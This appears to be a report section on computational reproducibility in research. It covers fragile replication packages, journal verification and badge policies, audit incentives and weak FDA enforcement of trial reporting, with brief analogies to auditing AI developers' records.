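The script switches to a folder, loads the add-on package dplyr, reads the file of workers, adds regional prices and compares the wages of people with and without training. On the economist's laptop, it prints an estimate of 0.077, which corresponds to the 8% in the article.

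Line 1 contains an absolute path, the full address of a folder on one computer. On any other computer the folder doesn't exist, so the script stops immediately. The economist could have prevented this by deleting the line and giving all file locations relative to the project folder. Trisovic and colleagues' clean-up automatically fixed every error of this type.

Line 2 loads whichever version of dplyr is installed. If dplyr isn't installed, the script stops. If a later version works differently, the script may stop at line 4, or finish and print a slightly different estimate with no warning. Reiss and colleagues recommend a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package. Free tools such as renv can write one, and a reader's computer can use it to install the same versions. Few authors provide one. Saju and colleagues found that 261 of 264 projects had no file describing the required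 software, and Trisovic and colleagues found that only two replication packages used renv.

Line 3 works, but it depends on an undocumented step. The economist made "workers_clean.csv" by opening the tax office's file in a spreadsheet and deleting unusable rows by hand. The script will print 0.077 for anyone who has the cleaned file, so a test that only runs the code would pass. But a reader who starts from the tax office's file cannot tell which rows to delete. A few more lines of code that drop rows by a stated rule would have fixed this. Gaps of this kind lowered the rate at *Psychological Science* from 58% to 28%.

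If the economist had also forgotten to deposit "prices.csv", line 4 would fail, and a reader could not run the script without finding or rebuilding the file. A missing file is a more serious fault than a bad path, which a reader can correct in a minute. The best protection against all of these faults is to run the package on a different computer, or to ask a colleague to do so without further instructions.

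Good instructions seem to help as well. Reiss and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,000 reproducibility tests in which people most often named inadequate documentation as the obstacle. At *Psychological Science*, teams fully reproduced the results from the final data for 14 of the 16 packages with a clear README, 14 of the 29 with an unclear one, and 11 of the 22 with none. The groups are small, and authors who write clear instructions may just be better organised. Still, a rule should probably require a README that a stranger can follow, since packages with an unclear one did no better than packages with none.

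### When the code runs but the numbers differ

Some discrepancies arise after the analysis, when authors type results into a manuscript by hand. The article by Trisovic and colleagues contains what looks like such a slip. Its abstract states that 56% of files failed after the clean-up, but the article reports 2,223 errors and 1,472 successes, which is a failure rate of 60%. In the same set of results, 56% is the success rate when the researchers combine the runs with and without clean-up. Authors can avoid such slips with R Markdown, a format that mixes text and code so that the computer inserts the numbers. Only 3% of the packages at Harvard contained an R Markdown file.

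Other discrepancies come from randomness in the calculation. Analyses that use random numbers, for instance to simulate data or draw repeated samples, give slightly different answers each time unless the authors fix a seed, the number from which the computer generates the random sequence. Reiss and colleagues advise authors to set and report one. They accept that exact agreement is sometimes impossible, as when an analysis relies on a commercial language model whose output varies even at its most predictable setting. In that case they suggest stating an acceptable range of results in advance and sharing the processed data, so that readers can at least repeat the later steps. The same approach would suit many claims about AI systems, where the same test, honestly run twice, can give different scores.

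The teams at *Psychological Science* still found at least one coding error or reporting problem in 42 of the 67 articles (about 63%). In 25 of these, the problems were minor and unlikely to change how anyone would read the results. In the other 17, at least one problem could affect the estimates, their statistical significance or their interpretation. Typical faults were errors in the code and mistakes in filtering the data or putting together the sample.

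A mismatch does not show which number is wrong. If the wage script prints 6% where the article has 8%, the economist may have made a mistake in the article, deposited an older version of the data or used software that has since changed, or the person checking may have made a mistake. Miske and colleagues stress that the analyst or the computing environment may cause a failed reproduction, and that the original result may still accurately report what the authors did.

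Files that change after publication make the cause even harder to find. Some teams at *Psychological Science* suspected that authors had altered their packages since the article appeared, so the teams could not tell whether an error had been there from the start. Most of the packages were on OSF, where ordinary project files stay editable. Saju and colleagues could no longer find the listed scripts for 32 of their 296 OSF projects. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio recommend archives that keep permanent versions, such as Harvard Dataverse or Zenodo. A rule for agent logs would also need to preserve each log as it stood at the time of the claim, for example by having the developer deposit a copy with someone else.

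## Does checking before publication make artifacts easier to check?

Checking before publication probably makes artifacts easier to check, although most of the measured gain comes from journals simply confirming that authors have supplied a complete package of data and code. After the business journal *Management Science* began to require and inspect these packages, the share of articles that outside reviewers could reproduce rose from about 7% to 68%. Some journals also run the code before accepting an article. They find that most packages need repairs, but there is little evidence on how much more often later readers can reproduce the results because of this step.

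### What journals check

Some journals accept a deposit without inspecting it. Others check only that the required files are present (a completeness check). A few run the code before publication and compare its output with the article's tables and figures (a reproduction check).

Suppose the wage study's package lacks the file "prices.csv", the script looks for a folder on the economist's laptop, and the output is 6% where the article reports 8%. If the journal doesn't inspect the package, a reader will be the first to discover these faults. A completeness check should catch the missing file if the inspector reads the script closely enough to notice that it needs one. A reproduction check should catch all three.

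Before 2019, the journals of the American Economic Association (AEA) required authors to deposit data and code packages but did not test whether the packages reproduced the results. *Reproducibility in Management Science* (Fišar, Greiner and colleagues, 2023) cites two studies of these packages. Glandon examined 39 articles from the *American Economic Review* for 2006 to 2008 and found a complete archive for only 20. Herbert and colleagues had economics undergraduates try to reproduce the results of 162 articles in another AEA journal, all of which used unrestricted data. That journal had given packages only a cursory review. The students fully reproduced 42% of the articles and partly reproduced another 43%.

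The AEA still uses a lighter check for *Papers and Proceedings*, its yearly volume of short papers. Under the checklist for the 2025 issue, the AEA's *Papers and Proceedings Deposit Evaluation*, authors must correct any item marked "Noncompliant" before the AEA accepts the deposit. If an item is marked "Absent", the AEA only suggests filling it in, to make the files easier to find. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Preparing Replication Packages for 2026 AEA Papers and Proceedings* (2026), these packages must still comply fully with the association's policy. Authors therefore remain responsible for faults that the lighter check does not look for.

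Volunteer editors at *Management Science* inspect the files and also try to run the code if authors have supplied both code and data, but they do not compare the output with the article. They would probably notice that the wage script stops at its first line, but not that it prints the wrong percentage.

More journals are doing reproduction checks. Among the 62 social science journals that Miske and colleagues sampled, 3% did them in 2018 and 19% did by mid-2025. Over the same period, the percentage that required authors to share data rose from 27% to 52%.

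### How the AEA checks an article

The AEA's Data Editor, Lars Vilhuber, runs a laboratory at Cornell University that has carried out reproduction checks since 2019. *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (Vilhuber, Son and colleagues, 2022) describes the laboratory's routine. The current rules, which date from February 2026, are in the AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy*.

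1. The authors deposit a package before final acceptance. It must include the code that cleans the data as well as the code that analyses them, even if the authors cannot publish the raw data. The README must also state the expected running time. At AEJ: Applied Economics, authors submit the package when they resubmit their revised article.
2. The lab assigns the case to the next available student, almost always an undergraduate. The student reads the article and the README, looks through the files, and notes any missing code or unexplained data sources. This can take a long time, because some articles combine dozens of datasets.
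3. The student and senior members of the lab may then discuss whether the lab can run the code. They consider the student's skills, the software, access to the data and the computing time. If necessary, they give the case to a more experienced student or an outside partner. Vilhuber (2025), in *Best Practices for Reproducible Science*, reports that outside parties do the check about a dozen times a year.
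4. The student runs the programs, following the README as closely as possible, and tries to obtain the results in the article. Some packages need a single command. Others have dozens of programs and steps that the student must do by hand, such as copying numbers into a table.
5. The student writes a report on what worked and what did not. A more experienced student reviews it, and then the Data Editor does so before it goes to the authors.
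6. The authors repair the package. If the student could not reproduce key tables or figures, the lab checks the new version as well, with the same student where possible.

Once the Data Editor accepts the deposit, it becomes the official version that goes with the article, and a separate policy governs later changes. This should prevent the kind of confusion over altered files that arose at *Psychological Science*.

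The check takes a lot of judgement. Students have to decide when a manual step is too burdensome and when a program has run so much longer than expected that something must be wrong. They discuss their cases with the Data Editor or other senior members at twice-weekly meetings. Regulators who wanted a similar check for AI records would need people with this kind of experience as well as a checklist.

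Most reports ask the authors to improve something. Authors often forget to name the add-on packages that their code needs. Vilhuber and colleagues also find it "surprisingly frequent" for a significant part of the code to be missing. Sometimes the missing code is for an appendix, but it can also be the code that cleans the data or produces a main result. When the lab requests changes, it nearly always asks for a better description of the data and small corrections to the code, such as adding a line that creates a folder the script expects. These are much the same faults that stopped the automatic tests of shared code. They are easier to fix before publication, while the authors still remember the project.

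### What the AEA's check costs

By the AEA Data Editor's latest count, the lab has written 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts, an average of 1.6 each. Most manuscripts go through at most two rounds. The totals include *Papers and Proceedings*, with 573 reports. The lab now handles about 400 articles a year. In 2022, a student typically had a case for 10 to 14 days, and the median time to full acceptance was between four and six weeks.

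So far 201 undergraduates have worked in the lab, after about 20 hours of training each. Seven graduate students and three recent graduates have also taken part. In 2022, about 15 to 20 undergraduates worked on cases each week. They worked up to ten hours a week during term, and the starting wage was $13.45 an hour.

Based on these figures, if 15 to 20 students worked ten hours a week all year, they would earn between $105,000 and $140,000 in total. The lab received 415 manuscripts in the most recent year that Vilhuber and colleagues describe, so each manuscript would take about 19 to 25 hours of student work and $250 to $340 in wages. The full cost is higher, because this rough estimate leaves out the Data Editor, the assistant data editor, the graduate students, the computing time and tuition waivers that Cornell contributes, and the time that authors spend on repairs.

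The AEA Data Editor expects the association to cut the budget in the coming years. The lab's capacity is also small compared with the volume of AI output. Checking the more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts released in October 2026 would take the lab well over a year, even if its students could check mathematics.

The lab records the faults it finds, but not how well later readers can use the packages it has approved. There is better evidence that data editors get authors to supply packages at all. Brodeur and colleagues found that the share of articles with packages rose from 59% to about 90%, and that much of the gain came in a data editor's first year.

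### *Management Science* before and after its policy

*Management Science* offers the most detailed before-and-after comparison. Until 2019, the journal encouraged authors to share data and code but did not require it. For articles submitted since June 2019, authors have had to supply a package of data and code before an accepted article goes into production. Authors who are not free to share their data must instead describe how they obtained it and built their dataset.

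Fišar and colleagues invited thousands of the journal's past reviewers to try the packages. They received 753 reports on 459 articles, 40 from before the policy and 419 from after it. The reviewers together spent more than 6,500 hours, with a median of four hours each. They worked only from the supplied materials, could not contact the authors, and had to document their attempts with log files or screenshots.

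An article counted as reproduced if all its main results came out exactly, or with only small differences that left the conclusions unchanged. This is a looser standard than the precise match that Miske and colleagues used. For the 294 articles with two reports, the researchers used the more favourable one, reasoning that a reviewer who had failed to get the data knew less than one who had succeeded. The two reviewers agreed on whether the article was reproducible in 86% of these cases.

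Before the policy, authors supplied packages for 12% of articles. Reviewers reproduced 55% of the ones they tested, or 6.6% of all articles from the period if those without a package count as failures. Some authors might have posted their files elsewhere, so the researchers searched for the files for a random 50 of the 292 articles without a package, but found none.

After the policy, reviewers reproduced 67.5% of the articles. They could not get the data for 29%, and for another 1% they could not meet the software or hardware requirements. Among the articles whose data and software they could use, they reproduced 95.3%. If the researchers use the less favourable report for each article that had two, this figure falls only to 91.4%.

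Fišar and colleagues tested the change with three regressions, each comparing the share of reproduced articles before and after the policy in a different set of articles.

| Articles included | Before the policy | After the policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, counting those without a package as failures | 6.6% | 67.5% | 60.9 points |
| Those with a package | 55.0% | 67.5% | 12.5 points |
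| Those whose data and software reviewers could use | 75.9% | 95.3% | 19.4 points |

The difference for all articles is very large and statistically significant. Most of it arises because packages now exist. If every author in the earlier period had supplied a package and reviewers had still succeeded with only 55% of them, the overall rate would have risen from 6.6% to 55%, about four fifths of the actual increase.

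Among articles with a package, the difference is much smaller and not statistically significant. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in nine (p = 0.109). The packages may still have improved, because the mix of articles changed too. More than half of the voluntary packages came from behavioural economics and decision analysis, where many researchers run their own experiments and can share the data. None came from finance, where data often belong to a commercial supplier. The policy brought in packages from every field, including many whose data reviewers could not get.

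The last comparison removes that obstacle by leaving out articles whose data or software reviewers could not use. The rate rises from 76% to 95%, a statistically significant increase. This suggests that the packages themselves improved, although the earlier group has only about 29 articles, all from authors who had volunteered.

The remaining failures also suggest that the inspection was useful. Reviewers failed to reproduce 136 of the later articles, and lack of access to the data was at least part of the reason in 88% of these failures. Missing code played a part in 13%, insufficient documentation in 7% and errors they could not fix in 5%. The reviewers obtained results that partly differed from the article in only 4%. Missing or broken code seems to have been a more common problem among the earlier packages, but only 18 of those failed, so the comparison is weak.

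### Did the policy cause the improvement?

Fišar and colleagues caution that their data do not strictly establish a causal effect. Authors may have become more willing to make their work reproducible for other reasons, and the journal may have varied in how strictly it enforced the policy. Older packages may also fail more often because software has changed since their authors wrote them. Still, the number of packages jumped so much and so suddenly that the policy very probably caused most of the increase. Gradual changes in attitude could more easily explain the smaller improvement in how well the packages worked.

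The study also can't separate the effect of the requirement from that of the inspection, because the journal introduced them together. The AEA journal whose packages received only a cursory review provides a rough comparison. Students at least partly reproduced 85% of its articles with unrestricted data, which Fišar and colleagues consider broadly similar to their own 95%. The two studies define success differently and cover different kinds of research, so the ten-point gap doesn't measure what inspection adds. But the comparison leaves open the possibility that the requirement produced most of the improvement.

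Editors at *Management Science* check a package after accepting the article, so Fišar and colleagues suggest making acceptance conditional on an approved package. They also suggest hiring a data editor, paying an outside agency, or asking one of the article's reviewers to check the package in the final round. The last idea looks feasible because the journal's reviewers spent a median of four hours each. That is much less than the rough estimate of 19 to 25 hours at the AEA, where students also examine the data sources and write detailed advice for authors. However, the *Management Science* reviewers were volunteers in an unusual project and might be less willing to do this work routinely.

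AI developers could face a similar choice of procedures. If few supply usable records, requiring records and doing a basic inspection might achieve most of the possible gain. Once nearly all supply records, further progress would depend on access to restricted material and on whether the records support the claims.

### Reproduction checks in political science

Reviewers at the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* test authors' data and code before publication. Fišar and colleagues cite Eubank's account of 24 packages that went through this review, of which only four reproduced the published results without modification. The other 20 would presumably have reached readers with their faults if nobody had run the code. This suggests that authors are poor judges of whether their packages work, but it doesn't show how many articles contained errors that mattered, because the count doesn't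 distinguish a missing folder from a wrong number.

The *American Journal of Political Science* has used an outside organisation, the Odum Institute, to verify packages for a fee. Vilhuber and colleagues note that such institutes rely mainly on graduate students and professionals, unlike the AEA's lab. Outside verification spares a journal from building its own team. It can also make the checker more independent of the editors, who may want to publish a striking result.

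Miske and colleagues sampled ten articles from this journal, published between 2009 and 2018. Their analysts tested six and precisely reproduced five. That is a good result, but six articles are very few, and the journal's figures do not separate articles that went through verification from those that did not.

In a much larger study, *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used an AI-assisted procedure to re-run 384 studies, with 3,382 statistical models, from articles published in the three top political science journals between 2010 and 2025. They conclude that verification requirements, combined with rules that oblige authors to archive their data, drive reproducibility. This is the strongest evidence for verification from political science, but because the conclusion is about the two requirements together, it doesn't show how much verification would achieve without an archiving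 rule.

### When a journal only checks for a link

*Behavior Research Methods*, a psychology journal, adopted a lighter procedure for articles submitted from 1 January 2020. It returns any submission that doesn't link to its materials. An editor can check for a link in a minute, but a working link may lead to an incomplete or unusable package.

*Assessing computational reproducibility in Behavior Research Methods* (Ellis, Towse and colleagues, 2024) compared 200 papers from before and after the change. The journal publishes new methods, so the materials included software, test materials and statistical code as well as data. Two researchers examined each paper independently, allowing up to an hour to get the materials working, and then agreed on scores for completeness and reusability from 1 (very poor) to 5 (exemplary). Reusability meant how easily an outsider could access and understand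 the materials. The ratings did not depend on recalculating the published results.

| Measure | Published 2019–2020 | Published 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 2.50 | 3.02 |
| Reusability (1 to 5) | 2.48 | 2.87 |
| Minutes to get materials working | 25.6 | 22.7 |

Only the improvement in completeness was statistically significant. The change in reusability fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), so it may be real but too small for a study of this size to confirm. The time saved could easily be due to chance, and the researchers could record a time for only 120 of the 200 papers. For the others, they often could not access the materials or got stuck immediately. Across both periods, only 16 papers (8%) received the top score for both completeness and reusability.

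Even the improvement in completeness may be only partly due to the policy. Links and software in the later papers had had less time to fail. The researchers also received lists with the older papers first, so they may have become better at finding materials by the time they reached the later ones. On the other hand, some of the papers published in 2021 could have been submitted before the policy began, which would make its effect look smaller.

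A regulator that checked only whether an AI company had attached its logs could expect a similar result. It would receive more files, but they might be hardly any easier for outsiders to use.

### A comparison across journals with different rules

Miske and colleagues also compared their results by journal policy. The figures below come from the accepted manuscript of their 2026 *Nature* article, which counts 145 tested articles, while the published version counts 143. The data availability figures cover all 600 sampled articles, and the reproduction rates cover only those that analysts tested.

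| Journal's policy when the article appeared | Data available | Articles tested | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 16% | 87 | 40% | 66% |
| Data required | 88% | 14 | 71% | 79% |
| Data and code required | 66% | 40 | 72% | 81% |
| Data, code and a reproduction check | 100% | 4 | 65% | 95% |

Compared with journals that had none of these requirements, journals with any of them had data available far more often, and analysts precisely reproduced a larger share of their articles. But that share was no higher in journals that ran reproduction checks than in those that only required sharing. This seems disappointing at first, because a package that passed such a check should give the same numbers again.

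The group with reproduction checks is far too small to support that conclusion. It has only four tested articles, and the 65% rate represents 2.6 of them, counting partial credit. If one more had been precisely reproduced, the rate would have been 90%. This group has the highest rate when approximate matches also count, but that figure is equally fragile. Miske and colleagues also estimated that the odds of a worse outcome were about 67% lower at journals with reproduction checks than at journals with no requirement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 96% lower to more than twice as high. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

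The difference between journals with and without sharing requirements is based on more articles, but it also has problems. In journals without a requirement, most of the data that analysts tested came from authors who chose to share, and such authors may be unusually careful, which would make the benefit of a requirement look smaller than it is. However, analysts tested 87 articles from these journals although the authors' data were available for only 82. They must have rebuilt the dataset for at least five, which makes success less likely and would make the benefit look larger.

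Journal policy is also closely tied to field. In 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals had at least one of the three requirements, compared with 7% of journals in other fields. Economists and political scientists may share more usable files because of their training or their colleagues' habits, regardless of what their journals require. Miske and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they already knew the reproduction results and the journals' current policies when they planned it. They treat the apparent benefit of journal policies as a hypothesis for further research.

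They also mention that a strict policy could backfire. If preparing a package is burdensome, some authors may deposit files that nobody else can use. More data would then be available, but the success rate among tested articles would fall. A reproduction check should limit this problem, because the journal can return an unusable package before publication. To measure how much it helps, a journal could randomly assign accepted articles to a completeness check or a reproduction check, then ask outsiders to try both sets of packages a few years later.

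## Do badges, audits and penalties work as cheaper enforcement?

Badges may persuade more authors to share data, but outsiders still cannot reproduce the results of many articles that carry them. Random audits could in theory replace checking every article, if authors expect a penalty when an audit finds a bad package. But journals have reasons to be lenient in those cases, and the US regulator that enforces the reporting of clinical trial results has rarely gone beyond warnings.

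Cheaper enforcement is attractive because full checks take skilled work. The French non-profit cascad, which checks code for economics journals, spends about ten hours on each article. *The Economics of Research Reproducibility* (Colliard, Hurlin and Pérignon, 2022) estimates that a single team could check the articles in most of the AEA's journals and the other four leading economics journals for about $365 each, or $221,000 a year. (Hurlin and Pérignon founded cascad.) A journal working alone would pay more per article, because it would spread the cost of access to a restricted dataset, roughly €5,000, over fewer articles. A later version of the study, *The Economics of Computational Reproducibility* (Hurlin, Colliard and Pérignon, 2024), calculates that coordination among journals could halve the cost of checking. Journals without such a budget may have to depend on volunteers, as *Management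 Science* does.

### Do badges increase sharing?

An open-data badge is an optional symbol on an article whose authors have put their data in a public archive. *Psychological Science* began offering badges in January 2014 to authors who applied when their article was accepted and gave evidence that they met the criteria. In *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016) compared 838 of the journal's articles from 2012 to May 2015 with 1,640 from four psychology journals that had no badges.

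Before the change, 2.5% of articles in *Psychological Science* reported open data. Afterwards the share averaged 22.8%, and it reached 39.4% in the first half of 2015. In the other four journals, the share fell from 3.3% to 2.1%.

The contrast is striking, but badges were not the only change. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* (Rowhani-Farid and Barnett, 2018) notes the critic Hilda Bastian's objection that the journal had introduced four other measures in the same year. Some of the researchers also worked for the Center for Open Science, which developed the badges.

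Rowhani-Farid and Barnett found a much smaller effect at *Biostatistics*. Since July 2009 the journal had printed badges on its articles, with a D for available data, a C for available code, and an R if an editor had also reproduced the results. They sampled 240 of its articles from 2006 to 2013 and 240 from *Statistics in Medicine*, which had no badges. Data sharing rose by 7.6 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 15), although it seems to have started rising before the badges were introduced. They found no effect on code sharing.

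By the time the researchers checked, 49 of the 76 *Biostatistics* articles that linked to data or code had broken links, at least partly because the publisher lost some supplementary files when it changed platforms in 2017. Counting the broken links as working hardly changed the estimates.

A randomised trial avoids the problem of other changes happening at the same time. Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020), in *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, enrolled 160 papers under review at that medical journal. All the authors received an email about data sharing, and for a random half of the papers the email also offered a badge. The researchers later dropped 49 papers, mostly because the journal had rejected them. Among the rest, 2 of 57 papers with the offer and 2 of 54 without it shared data that anyone could download.

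The odds ratio was 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 9.0. The control group's rate was about 4%, so an odds ratio of 9 would mean that about 26% of authors shared. The trial therefore makes a jump to 39% unlikely at *BMJ Open*, but it can't rule out a smaller but still useful effect. Its participants had volunteered, so they were probably more open to sharing than most authors.

Badges may work better in psychology, where patient confidentiality is less often an obstacle. How a journal presents them may also matter. Brian Nosek, one of Kidwell's co-authors, suggested that badges need a stronger signal from the journal than one email. *Psychological Science* displayed them on articles, on its website and in weekly announcements.

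### Are the packages with badges better?

More sharing is useful only if readers can use the files. Kidwell and colleagues also inspected the data that authors said were on a website or in an archive. "Complete" in the table means the data seemed sufficient to reproduce the results.

| Articles reporting online data | Available | Correct | Usable | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four journals without badges (37 articles) | 41% | 27% | 22% | 16% |
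| *Psychological Science* before badges (10) | 90% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| *Psychological Science* after, no badge (18) | 78% | 72% | 56% | 39% |
| *Psychological Science* after, with badge (46) | 100% | 91% | 76% | 83% |

Part of the gap between the last two rows must come from sorting, since authors with good files are more likely to apply for a badge and to get one. But sorting within the journal can't explain everything, because with the two groups combined, 70% of the later datasets were complete, compared with two of the ten earlier ones.

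These figures rest on a brief look at the files, and a fuller test gave a worse result. In *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021) tried to recalculate some of the main numbers in 25 articles with badges whose data had passed all four of Kidwell's criteria. They succeeded for nine articles (36%) without help and for another six after asking the authors. Of 789 numbers, 37 still differed from the published values by more than 10%, though none of the discrepancies seemed to affect an article's conclusions. The usual cause was an unclear description of the analysis, and only six articles came with scripts.

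Five years after badges began, *Psychological Science* published its first issue in which every research article had one. In *What's in a badge?*, Crüwell, Apthorp and Baker (2023) report that at least three researchers tried to reproduce each of the issue's 14 articles. They rated one as exactly reproducible, three as reproducible with minor deviations, six as partly reproducible, and four as mostly or entirely not reproducible. Eight articles lacked code or other information needed for an exact reproduction.

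The journal had awarded these badges based on a form that authors filled in themselves. Its guidelines asked for code, but the form did not mention it, as the editor-in-chief acknowledged in a note published with the audit. Authors could therefore have filled in the form honestly without sharing their scripts. The audit covers a single issue, and some of the code may have worked in 2019 and stopped working later. Even so, readers could clearly infer less from the badge than they might have assumed. The case fits a criticism that *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency* repeats, that badges can become a goal in themselves.

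Crüwell and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility during peer review, or replacing the single badge with a list of what the authors have shared. Such a list takes almost no work and would suit AI records too. "Agent logs for all test runs, no reasoning traces" is more informative than a general transparency label, and easier to prove wrong.

### When would random audits be enough?

A journal could also inspect a few packages thoroughly and leave the rest alone. Whether this would persuade authors to prepare good packages depends on four quantities:

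- *p* is the chance that the journal audits a given article.
- *d* is the chance that an audit detects the faults in a bad package.
- *L* is what the author loses if that happens.
- *c* is the extra cost of preparing a good package.

An author who prepares a good package pays *c*. An author who cuts corners saves *c* but loses *L* with probability *p* × *d*, which comes to *p* × *d* × *L* on average. Good preparation is therefore at least as attractive when

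*p* × *d* × *L* ≥ *c*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the economist in the wage study needs 20 extra hours to prepare the files properly, the journal audits one article in ten, and an audit catches 80% of bad packages. For the threat of an audit to justify the extra work, the penalty for being caught must be at least as bad as losing 20 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8) = 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. Losing the publication would probably be that bad, but getting an email asking for the missing file would not.

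At ten hours per check, a journal with 400 articles a year would need 400 hours to audit a tenth of them, compared with 4,000 hours to check them all. But the audits have to be thorough. If the auditor only made sure that the files opened and caught 20% of bad packages, the necessary loss would rise to 1,000 hours. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues needed an average of three minutes to confirm that a dataset opened and contained data, while the recalculations by Hardwicke and colleagues took a median of seven hours per article.

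If the journal never applies the penalty, *L* is zero and the condition fails however many articles the journal audits. Even if it penalises one in ten of the authors it catches, the average loss in the example falls from 20 hours to two, and cutting corners saves the economist 18 hours.

Asking authors to repair a bad package is also a very weak penalty. If the repair takes as long as doing the work properly at first, *L* equals *c*, and the condition holds only if *p* × *d* is 1, which means the journal must audit every article and catch every bad package. Checks before publication can work without fines partly because they cover every article and a failed check also delays publication.

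An audit can also fail a good package, for instance when a software update has broken its code. Careful authors then risk a penalty too. If the chance of this is *f*, the condition becomes *p* × (*d* − *f*) × *L* ≥ *c*. With *f* at 10%, the loss required in the example rises from 250 to about 286 hours. Heavy penalties are hard to justify if these false failures are common.

The calculation, like the earlier model of misreporting, is of little use for understanding honest oversights. There is also little direct evidence on how authors respond to the threat of an audit. Glandon's audit of the *American Economic Review* measured compliance but did not test whether audits improve it, and the measurement was open to dispute. According to Colliard and colleagues, Glandon put compliance at 80% by counting 11 articles with proprietary data as compliant. McCullough objected that the team had verified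 the results of only nine articles and fully reproduced five.

### Why journals may go easy on authors

*L* depends on the journal, and a journal may not want to impose it. Colliard and colleagues model this with two journals that compete for both authors and readers. Each journal sets its fees and a required level of reproducibility, which readers value but authors find burdensome. Because authors can publish an article in only one journal while readers can read both, the journals compete harder for authors, and each can attract articles from the other by requiring less reproducibility.

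Colliard and colleagues prove that competition between journals generally leads to a lower requirement than a planner would choose on behalf of readers, even though both journals in the model try to maximise their readership. The more interchangeable the journals are to authors, the lower the requirement falls.

Finance journals fit the model. An initiative to raise standards at the three leading finance journals began in 2010 but failed, partly because authors could take their best papers to top economics journals instead. The *American Economic Review* could demand more because publication there is so valuable to authors.

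Editors may overestimate the risk that requiring authors to share data and code would drive away their best ones. The *Journal of Financial Economics* encouraged sharing without requiring it, and only 67 of its 1,347 articles from 2010 to 2020 had data or code on the journal's website. Colliard and colleagues found no sign that senior or highly cited authors were less willing to share. But with so few articles that had shared material, they could have missed a modest difference, and authors may react differently to a requirement than to encouragement.

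Editors may be tempted to overlook violations even when their journal has a strict policy. By the time an editor discovers that a package is inadequate, the article may have gone through several rounds of revision and convinced the referees. Stopping it would deprive the journal of a promising article for little benefit. Colliard and colleagues therefore favour giving the decision to a data editor or an outside agency that has no part in choosing articles. They also suggest common standards across journals, so that authors gain less by submitting elsewhere.

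The model simplifies a great deal, for example by treating all submitted articles as equally good. It shows that competition can keep standards too low, but not how much of the problem in economics is due to competition. The same pressure could arise if AI developers were free to choose their auditors, since an auditor known to be strict might lose customers.

### A legal duty with few penalties

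A regulator does not have to compete for the companies it oversees, so it should find penalties easier to impose. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 suggests that this is not enough to ensure compliance. This US law requires the people responsible for certain clinical trials to post results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov. According to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, the Act effectively came into force for trials due after January 2018. DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that many trials had missed the deadline.

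The penalties look serious as written. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* lists a public notice of noncompliance, the loss of federal grants, and fines of up to $10,000 for all violations in a single proceeding. Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* also mentions fines of up to $10,000 a day.

In 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 29.6% of the trials it analysed lacked results. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 responsible parties, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. The true rate of noncompliance may be lower, because Citeline reports that the FDA's criteria seem to have included trials with permission to delay and trials whose results were still in quality review. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*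 notes that the FDA also did not disclose which period it had examined.

Formal action has been rare. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and spring 2026, and eight formal notices since 2021. Many recipients of a preliminary notice may have posted their results, making a formal notice unnecessary, but the totals don't show how many did. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (2026) reports that the latest letters went to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

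The FDA has been even more reluctant to impose fines. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned it to publish its preliminary notices and fine those who fail to comply. The FDA agreed to publish the notices but refused the request on fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. An FDA spokesperson quoted in RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* described the 2026 reminders as outreach to promote "voluntary compliance", with notices and fines possible later.

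The threat of fines appears weak on a rough calculation. If all eight formal notices had each led to a $10,000 fine, the average across 2,200 parties would be about $36, not counting any daily fines. That is trivial compared with the cost of preparing a trial's results for publication.

Missing results are easy to detect, because anyone can look up whether a trial has posted them, and the Bennett Institute's website lists overdue trials by sponsor and days overdue. In the audit condition, *p* and *d* are both high, but the expected *L* is close to zero. Still, about 70% of the trials in the FDA's analysis had results, so a legal duty may achieve a good deal through habit, reputation or fear of future fines. A rule on AI records that relied on fines nobody expected might still leave a large minority of developers not complying.

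### Checks after publication

Outsiders can also check articles after publication, which requires little from the journal. Economists can already use the Social Science Reproduction Platform to record attempts to reproduce an article's results, but a reader of the original article may never see them. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) proposes that machine-learning journals and conference proceedings handle reports of these checks themselves.

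Under their proposal, any independent research group could pick a published article, test its claims and submit a report. The report would have to identify the claims, compare the new results with the published ones and link to archived code. Getting the code to run would not be enough. Reviewers would then decide whether the article earned a badge. There would be separate badges for results obtained with the authors' code and for results obtained with new code written from the article's description. Each badge would link from the article's record to the report.

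Negative reports would also go through review, and the authors could reply. If the reviewers confirmed the problem, the journal would link the report to the article and consider a correction or retraction. A system that rewarded only successes would tempt people to report matching numbers and keep quiet about flaws.

The scheme depends on volunteers, who may prefer famous articles and may lack the computing power to test results from large companies. López-Moreno and colleagues would limit each article to two badges to spread the effort across more articles. They also expect some people to submit fabricated reports and propose investigating any team whose badge turns out to be undeserved. Keeping the reports with the journal also helps preserve them. Papers with Code, a popular website that linked machine-learning papers to independent code, disappeared in mid-2025, and some of its records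 are now lost.

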